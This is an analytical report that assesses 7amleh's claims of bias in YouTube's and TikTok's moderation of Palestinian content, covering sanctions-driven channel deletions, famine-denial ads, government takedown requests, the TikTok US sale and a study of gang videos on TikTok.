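7amleh compares the warning on the Algerian video with the ministry's graphic ads and concludes that YouTube discriminates. But YouTube reviews ads and ordinary videos through different systems. Ads need approval under stricter rules than the community guidelines that cover ordinary videos. The ad system can be too lenient and the video system too strict without anyone favouring Israel. A fairer test would compare Israeli and Palestinian ads, or Israeli and Palestinian videos, with similar images.

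A dispute inside YouTube bears more directly on bias than the ads do, because it concerned a considered decision about an ordinary video. Fortune (2024), summarising a WIRED article, described a Hebrew rap song that praised bombing and shooting in Gaza and referred to Hamas fighters as rats. YouTube kept it up, reasoning that the song attacked Hamas and that hate speech rules don't protect terrorist organisations. Some employees objected that the song also used "Amalek", the biblical name for an enemy of Israel, and therefore called for genocide against Palestinians in general. Google staff told WIRED that YouTube had largely stopped explaining such decisions internally after October 2023, although a spokesperson said the flow of information had increased. Evidence that YouTube had removed a comparable Arabic song would make the case for bias much stronger.

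YouTube doesn't break down its removal figures by region, as 7amleh itself complains, so it's impossible to tell from them how many of the removed accounts or videos were Palestinian. The company removed more than 20 million accounts between October and December 2023, twice as many as in the previous quarter. 7amleh cites this as a sign that YouTube removed more than usual during the war, but the vast majority of the removals were for spam, misleading content and scams. Hateful abuse accounted for 0.5%, or about 100,000 accounts worldwide. YouTube also removed nine million videos, in line with its existing trend. Users appealed against 355,975 of those video removals and won 29,360 appeals, about 8%.

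### Who can earn money

None of the three creators who reported demonetisation or strikes lives in the Palestinian territories. Creators who do live there have no YouTube advertising income to lose, because the platform's Partner Program, which shares revenue with creators, excludes them. According to 7amleh, the programme was available in 137 countries in 2024, including Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt. Google's *Overview of the expanded YouTube Partner Program* states that creators need 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours of viewing in a year or 10 million views of short videos in 90 days to share advertising revenue. The channel must also be based in an eligible country or region, so creators in the Palestinian territories cannot qualify however large their audience.

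Palestine is probably still excluded. In April 2026, Google's *Check eligibility for access to the expanded YouTube Partner Program* listed Palestine's four neighbours but not Palestine. That list has just 98 entries and covers only the expanded programme, which gives smaller channels earlier access to features such as paid memberships. A country missing from it could still belong to the main programme.

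Payment would be a problem even if YouTube opened the programme. In the 7amleh paper *Palestinian Access to Digital Economy Platforms*, Alshurafa (2026) found that PayPal excludes Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza and that other payment companies exclude or severely limit them. Some people get around this by using relatives' accounts or registering a company abroad. A similar workaround may explain why one of Nazzal's interviewees, a Palestinian in the West Bank, complained that YouTube had cut off his advertising income.

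This complaint depends less on interpretation than 7amleh's others about YouTube, because it concerns a published condition that applies to everyone in a territory. 7amleh can prove it without a sample of creators. However, the condition doesn't depend on a video's content, so better moderation wouldn't change it.

### The deleted human rights channels

In October 2025, YouTube deleted the channels of three Palestinian human rights organisations: Al-Haq in the West Bank, and the Al Mezan Center for Human Rights and the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights in Gaza. The Intercept (2025) counted more than 700 lost videos. They included testimony from Palestinians who said Israeli forces had tortured them, and an investigation into the killing of the Palestinian American journalist Shireen Abu Akleh. Copies of some survive on Facebook, Vimeo and the Internet Archive, but there is no full list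 of what YouTube deleted.

A month earlier, the US government had imposed sanctions on the three groups for helping the International Criminal Court investigate Israelis. YouTube confirmed to The Intercept that it had deleted the channels because of the sanctions, and a spokesperson said Google was "committed to compliance with applicable sanctions and trade compliance laws". YouTube left up videos by the groups that were hosted on other channels. That fits its explanation, since if YouTube had objected to the footage itself, it would have had the same reason to remove those copies.

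Two of the groups said YouTube had given them a different reason. Al-Haq said its 3 October notice stated that its content violated YouTube's guidelines, and the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights said YouTube had cited its community guidelines. Al Mezan said it got no warning before its channel disappeared on 7 October. An organisation that believes it has broken a content rule will defend its videos, which won't help if the actual reason for the removal is US sanctions.

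Whether the law required the deletions is disputed. Katherine Gallagher, a lawyer at the Center for Constitutional Rights in New York, told The Intercept that the statute behind the sanctions exempts information, including documents and videos. Google could reply that running a channel for a sanctioned group is a service, not just an exchange of information. Front Line Defenders' *OPT/Israel* (2026), a statement on the first anniversary of the sanctions, notes that companies may drop sanctioned groups out of fear or internal policy even where the law seems to permit the relationship. Earlier in 2025, YouTube had shut the channel of Addameer, a Palestinian prisoners' rights group, after UK Lawyers for Israel wrote to point out that the group was under US sanctions.

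On 23 November 2026, a federal judge barred the Trump administration from punishing Americans for sharing information with the three groups, according to *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine* (Hurowitz, 2026). Earlier rulings had protected only the people who sued. If hosting a channel counts as sharing information, the new ruling gives Google less reason to fear penalties.

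Qadi accurately describes the deletions as state pressure that US technology companies carried out. The remedies 7amleh usually seeks, such as better classifiers and more careful moderators, therefore wouldn't have saved the channels. The deletions also show that case counts are a poor measure of harm, since 7or would record three deleted channels as three cases, however many videos disappeared with them.

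### The famine advertisements

On 22 August 2025, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, a UN-backed initiative that grades hunger, reported a famine in Gaza. The same day, the Israeli Government Advertising Agency launched a campaign denying the famine and paid to promote two videos on the Foreign Ministry's YouTube channel, the German broadcaster DW found. One of the ministry's videos included the statement "There is food in Gaza. Any other claim is a lie."

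This time the spending is better documented. Drop Site News, in an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reported a $45 million campaign with Google. Eurovision News Spotlight's *'Freedom Not Terror'* describes an agreement worth almost €40 million, about the same amount, for six months of advertising. Even if Semrush's estimate for October 2023 was right, the new agreement was worth six times as much. It covered more than the famine videos, so the total is not what those videos cost.

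Google received many complaints about the ads. Polish government experts on disinformation also complained about Israeli videos on hunger in Gaza, and Notes from Poland reported that Google rejected their complaints. In October 2025, the Washington Post reported on an internal email that, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, showed Google had reviewed the ads and found that they didn't violate its policies.

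The ruling is hard to defend. Footage of a stocked market can be genuine, but food in some places doesn't disprove a famine, particularly when most people can't afford it. The ad also called every contrary claim a lie. ITdaily's *Israeli Propaganda Campaign via Google Paused after Removal of Ads* reported in September that the campaign had paused, but the Israeli agency later ran new ads on Google's platforms.

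The email supports 7amleh's argument more strongly than the graphic ads of 2023 do. Google could say its review had missed those ads, and it removed about 30 after reporters asked about them. In 2025, Google considered the complaints and sided with the advertiser. That could reflect favouritism towards Israel, reluctance to lose a large customer, or a general policy of not judging governments' claims about a war. Google's rulings on similar ads from other governments would help distinguish these explanations, but 7amleh cites none.

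## TikTok: a cooperative platform, then a disputed sale

7amleh has generally been milder about TikTok than about X or Meta. One danger Nashif described before the war came from other users. In VICE's *Young Palestinians Are Leaning Into TikTok*, he said that armies of trolls harass Palestinians on social media and that organised groups mass-report their posts to get them taken down. Some of these campaigns ran through Act.il, an app and website that worked with Israel's Ministry of Strategic Affairs. Nashif said it sent hundreds or even thousands of people to report a post, often one that only showed a Palestinian flag.

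Mass reporting can get a harmless video removed even when reviewers are usually right. Suppose a reviewer wrongly removes a harmless video 2% of the time, and every report leads to a fresh review. A hundred reports would then give the video an 87% chance of being removed. A platform can avoid this by reviewing each video only once, however many people report it.

The users VICE interviewed disagreed about TikTok. Ahmed Khalifa, a law student in Canada who made political videos, found it far less biased than its rivals. Yahya Sager, who posts parkour videos from Gaza, said TikTok had often deleted his videos when they included a Palestinian flag or a patriotic song. TikTok also deleted the account of QNN, a Palestinian news network, and restored it after QNN publicised the deletion. QNN's editor said TikTok never explained either decision. TikTok told VICE that it sometimes makes mistakes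 and corrects them on appeal.

### The 2023 briefing

In its autumn 2023 briefing, 7amleh said that violations on TikTok were less widespread than on other platforms and that the company had responded better. TikTok had wrongly removed several prominent accounts, including one belonging to Mondoweiss, a news site that covers Palestine, but reinstated them under pressure from civil society groups. TikTok had also taken down much of the content that those groups reported, but 7amleh thought it still moderated Hebrew content too little.

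Those two observations are consistent if TikTok acts on reports but is poor at finding Hebrew incitement by itself. CyberWell's finding that TikTok removes far more antisemitic posts than X or YouTube would also be consistent with this, since CyberWell reports posts to TikTok directly. But 7amleh's praise is based on its own dealings with the company. The briefing attributes 627 of 1,009 7or cases to Meta and gives no number for TikTok.

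### The Cyber Unit's requests

TikTok was also responsive to the Israeli government. According to the briefing, the Cyber Unit had sent TikTok 1,240 takedown requests, more than it sent Twitter and Instagram combined, but fewer than the 2,150 it sent Facebook. A representative of the unit said TikTok granted 85% of its requests and Meta 90%. For TikTok, that comes to about 1,050 requests.

An 85% compliance rate doesn't show how many of the removals were wrong, because that depends on what the unit asked TikTok to remove. TikTok could have granted nearly all the requests under its own rules if they mostly concerned videos celebrating the killing of civilians, but nearly all the removals would be over-moderation if the requests mostly concerned criticism of the war. TikTok publishes the number of government requests and how it responded, but someone independent would have to look at the videos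 to judge the decisions.

The requests could also lead to unequal treatment even if every post TikTok removed broke its rules. If the unit searches for violations by Palestinians and no office with similar access searches for Hebrew incitement, TikTok will enforce the same rules more often against Palestinians.

In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TikTok response on heightened human rights due diligence in OPT/Israel*, TikTok says it set up a command centre after 7 October and added Arabic- and Hebrew-speaking moderators. It also says that in the first months of the war it removed over 1.5 million videos in Israel and Palestine for breaking its rules, and cut off over 46,000 livestreams there. If each Cyber Unit request concerned one video, the 1,050 that TikTok granted would be less than 0.1% of the videos removed. So most mistakes, whether removing content wrongly or wrongly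 leaving it up, probably came from TikTok's ordinary moderation.

TikTok did not break the 1.5 million down by language or say how many videos it restored on appeal. It said it had consulted the UN human rights office, the Anti-Defamation League, the World Jewish Congress and SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group, among others. It named no Palestinian organisation, which is a little surprising given how warmly 7amleh described TikTok's cooperation.

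### Did TikTok favour the Palestinian side?

Many of TikTok's critics make the opposite complaint. According to Arab News' *Palestinian activists turn to TikTok amid Israeli anger over 'propaganda videos'*, Israel accused the platform before the war of inflaming the security situation. TikTok rejected the accusation. Thousands of activists moved to TikTok to escape restrictions on Facebook.

JNS's *TikTok amplified pro-Hamas content during Israel-Gaza war* describes a study by Cybersecurity for Democracy, a US research centre, that found 17 pro-Palestinian posts for every pro-Israeli one. This ratio is the best evidence for favouritism, but it can arise simply because more users want to post about Palestinians. The study also found that posts on the two sides tended to get similar traction, which undercuts the headline. If TikTok were boosting one side, that side's posts should usually do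 better.

Equal traction doesn't quite settle whether TikTok's recommendations enlarged the audience for pro-Palestinian videos. With 17 times as many videos competing for viewers, each might be expected to get a smaller audience, unless the total audience was also about 17 times as large. TikTok could have enlarged that audience through its recommendations, or it could already have been that large. Only TikTok has the data to tell which.

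The timing of the posts gives some support to the innocent explanation. Moulton (2024) reported Northeastern University research showing that pro-Israeli posts declined steadily after the Hamas attack, as posts usually do after a major news event, while pro-Palestinian posts followed the pattern of a prolonged social movement. This would be expected if the attack prompted the pro-Israeli posts and the continuing war prompted the pro-Palestinian ones.

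The numbers also limit what 7amleh can claim. TikTok may have wrongly removed thousands of Palestinian videos, but it can't have suppressed the Palestinian side very effectively if that side outnumbered the other by 17 to 1.

### The sale of the US business

In 2024 the US Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the American business. 7amleh objected to the ban at the time. In November 2025 it joined nine other groups in opposing the sale. They argued in 7amleh's *Civil Society Express Concern over the Impending Sale of U.S. TikTok* (2025) that the sale would do nothing for users' privacy and would harm their access to information about Palestine.

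7amleh's view of TikTok's existing moderation had hardly changed. The groups acknowledged cases of censorship and hate speech, but called TikTok's policies "less suppressive of Palestinian narratives" than those of other platforms. They worried about what new owners would do.

Their evidence was mainly statements by powerful people. Mitt Romney, a former Republican presidential candidate, had linked the effort to ban TikTok to concern about pro-Palestinian content. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had called the sale "the most important purchase going on right now". Executives at Oracle, a leading investor in the deal, had said that people who weren't for America or Israel shouldn't work there. The groups also said that Israel was offering influencers around $7,000 for each post supporting it.

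Romney's remark is good evidence that some politicians disliked TikTok because of the opinions posted there. None of the statements describes a plan to change how TikTok moderates posts, although an owner with strong views might not announce one. The groups' requests to the new company would be sensible whoever owned it: unbiased rules, resources to stop incitement, checks on its human rights impact, and a clear way to appeal.

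Complaints about TikTok in the United States began well before the sale. In January 2025, a reporter at 404 Media found that TikTok repeatedly removed the comment "free palestine" from one account but left it up from another. The first account could still post "free shavacado", a nonsense phrase. TikTok said its policies and algorithms hadn't changed and that it expected some instability while it restored its US service. A general fault should have affected the nonsense phrase too, so something was probably filtering the words "free palestine" on that account before the new owners took over.

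The sale went through in January 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Palestinian Journalist Bisan Owda Says TikTok Permanently Banned Her Account*, the new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, belongs mainly to American firms such as Oracle and Silver Lake, and ByteDance keeps a smaller stake. Users soon complained of delayed uploads and missing posts, including posts critical of President Trump. TikTok blamed a technical problem at a data centre.

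### Bisan Owda's account

Bisan Owda is a journalist in Gaza whose documentary with Al Jazeera's AJ+ won an Emmy in 2024. On 28 January 2026, days after the sale, she announced on Instagram that TikTok had permanently banned her account, which had 1.4 million followers. Truthout (2026) reported that the account appeared banned that day and the next. In Al-Quds' *Restrictions targeting Palestinian content.. What happened to Bisan Owda's TikTok account?* (2026), Owda said TikTok had given her no way to appeal and had notified her that she could not recover the account or download its data.

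Bisan Owda's account came back within hours of her video, according to Dawn's *Award-winning Palestinian journalist Bisan Owda's TikTok account restored after reported ban* (2026). But people had to type her full username to find it, and TikTok told her that many of her posts were "ineligible for recommendation". This reduced visibility matters especially on TikTok, where people mostly watch videos that the recommendation system picks for them.

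In The New Arab's *TikTok 'bans' Gaza journalist Bisan Owda account with 1.4 million followers* (2026), a TikTok spokesperson said the company had "temporarily restricted" Owda's account in September 2025 because of a possible risk of impersonation, then reinstated it after a further review. The latest video on the account partly supports this explanation. It dated from September and had only 14,700 views, while her videos usually drew between 100,000 and a million. If the account's problems began then, they began four months before the sale.

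The explanation still doesn't account for what happened in January. If the restriction lasted until then, TikTok took four months to confirm that a famous journalist was running her own account. If TikTok had lifted it earlier, the risk of impersonation in September doesn't explain why the account appeared banned in late January. It also doesn't explain why videos she made herself remained ineligible for recommendation afterwards.

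Owda blamed politics, citing Netanyahu's remarks on social media and an interview in which, according to IBTimes UK, TikTok's chief executive described treating "Zionist" as a protected term when people use it as an insult. He also said TikTok had tripled the number of accounts it banned for hateful activity, and that more than two dozen Jewish organisations passed it information. But the bans tripled in 2024, under the old owners. The new company also runs only the American business, while Owda posts from Gaza. Her case is fairly strong evidence that TikTok made a bad decision, but it only weakly suggests that the sale was the cause.

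TikTok restored the accounts of Owda, Mondoweiss and QNN after each case had attracted public attention. That is reassuring for well-known journalists, but a user with 300 followers who loses an account is unlikely to get news coverage.

### The rise in reported cases

The number of TikTok cases in 7or rose around the time of the sale. In 7amleh's monthly reports, TikTok accounted for 37 of 384 cases in August 2025 (*384 violations against Palestinian Digital Rights*, 2025), 14 of 306 in September (*306 violations*, 2025), 24 of 305 in November (*305 violations*, 2025) and 49 of 300 in December (*300 violations*, 2025). It averaged 50 cases a month in the first three months of 2026.

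The new owners can't have caused the jump in December, because they took over in January. After they did, the monthly average barely moved.

The jump also doesn't seem to involve censorship. December's platform figures add up to 277 rather than 300, and 7amleh recorded exactly 277 cases of violent and harmful content that month. All 49 TikTok cases were therefore probably harmful posts by other users. Censorship cases across all platforms fell from 77 in August to 23 in December.

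7amleh may simply have been paying more attention to TikTok. Its researchers were collecting TikTok videos for a study of organised crime between 26 November and 8 December, and they could have noticed and logged more harmful posts while doing so. News about the sale may also have prompted users to report problems they would otherwise have ignored.

The new owners control only TikTok's American business, so a better way to test their effect would be to post the same videos about Gaza from accounts in the United States and another country, such as Canada. Researchers could then compare how many videos TikTok removes from each set of accounts and how many people see the rest. A gap that appeared only after January 2026 would be hard to explain without the new owners. 7amleh's monthly reports can't be used to find such a gap because they don't separate American users from others.

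### Organised crime on TikTok

In the study it was working on that winter, 7amleh makes a very different complaint, that TikTok removes too few of the videos posted by criminal gangs and recommends them too widely. 7amleh (2026) launched the study in July 2026 to show how the gangs use TikTok among Palestinian citizens of Israel. Gang violence in their communities is severe. According to +972 Magazine's *On TikTok, Palestinians in Israel are a scroll away from organized crime* (2026), Palestinians made up 252 of Israel's 305 murder victims in 2025, though they are 21% of the population.

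For *Algorithms of Violence*, Kana'ana (2026) used a 7amleh language model and a short list of keywords to pick 1,083 posts from thousands of videos. She chose 60 with a mix of high, medium and low engagement for close analysis. She also interviewed four specialists in crime or digital media and ran a focus group with six people who work with young people. She could not interview teenagers because wartime restrictions banned gatherings, and she had trouble reaching people with direct experience of the gangs.

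Some of the posts are plainly criminal. Gangs advertised for drivers to take part in shootings, smuggling or car thefts, offering 1,500 to 5,000 shekels for 10 to 15 minutes' work. Other posts advertised counterfeit banknotes or debt collection by force. One debt collector's video drew 35 comments, all from people interested in the service. TikTok's rules ban recruitment for criminal organisations and trade in counterfeit money, so leaving these posts up is under-moderation by its own standards.

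The table gives Kana'ana's figures for six types of post, with the average calculated from her totals. The types overlap, so their counts add up to more than 1,083.

| Type of post | Posts | Views (millions) | Average views per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, illegal sales and other criminal business | 101 | 15.4 | 152,000 |
| Words and images of violence, weapons or drugs | 205 | 14.7 | 72,000 |
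| Building a gang's name and reputation | 312 | 29.4 | 94,000 |
| Displays of wealth | 228 | 23.0 | 101,000 |
| References to crime dramas and foreign mafias | 167 | 16.7 | 100,000 |
| Loyalty among gang members | 259 | 24.1 | 93,000 |

Kana'ana concludes that TikTok's recommendation system appears to amplify this material, especially when it is shocking or gets a strong reaction. Her figures don't support that very well. The posts that evoke violence most directly had the fewest views on average, even though viewers were more likely to like, share, download or comment on them than on posts of any other type. If shock and engagement drove recommendations, those posts should have had the most views.

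More fundamentally, a view count doesn't show how viewers found a video. They could have followed the account, searched for a gang's name or received a link from a friend. Kana'ana didn't compare the posts with ordinary videos from the same towns, or set up test accounts to see what TikTok recommended. She relies on an Amnesty International study about self-harm to show how quickly the system can lead someone to harmful videos. Her claim about amplification may well be right, but her study shows only that the posts had a large audience.

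Most of the videos came from anonymous accounts that she couldn't link to gangs, and she thinks many were made by young people copying the style. She doesn't blame TikTok alone for the violence, and also points to poverty, discrimination and police neglect.

TikTok replied to similar criticism from +972 Magazine in April 2026, before 7amleh published the study. It said that it removes content that breaks its rules, that its definition of a threat doesn't change with dialect or coded language, and that it employs Arabic-speaking moderators who know the region, including Israel. But the definition is useful only if moderators recognise the content, and Kana'ana found gangs using slang for drugs and placing images of football nets or spider webs over pictures of guns to get past automated checks.

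The authorities' choice of what to report may also matter. Citing a session of Israel's parliament, Kana'ana says that in the six months after 7 October 2023 the police sent TikTok more than 1,590 requests to delete accounts for inflammatory content and only 50 to delete criminal ones. If TikTok relies heavily on reports, as its handling of Hebrew posts suggests, the gangs faced a much lower risk of losing their accounts than people posting about the war.

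Some of Kana'ana's remedies could worsen the problem 7amleh complained about earlier. She wants TikTok to restrict criminal content as it is posted and to develop ways to predict criminal behaviour. An automated filter trained on black clothes, motorcycles and boastful Arabic captions would also block posts by many teenagers with no links to crime. Her proposal for a local review team of Palestinian specialists is safer, provided the team checks the filter's decisions before TikTok acts on them.
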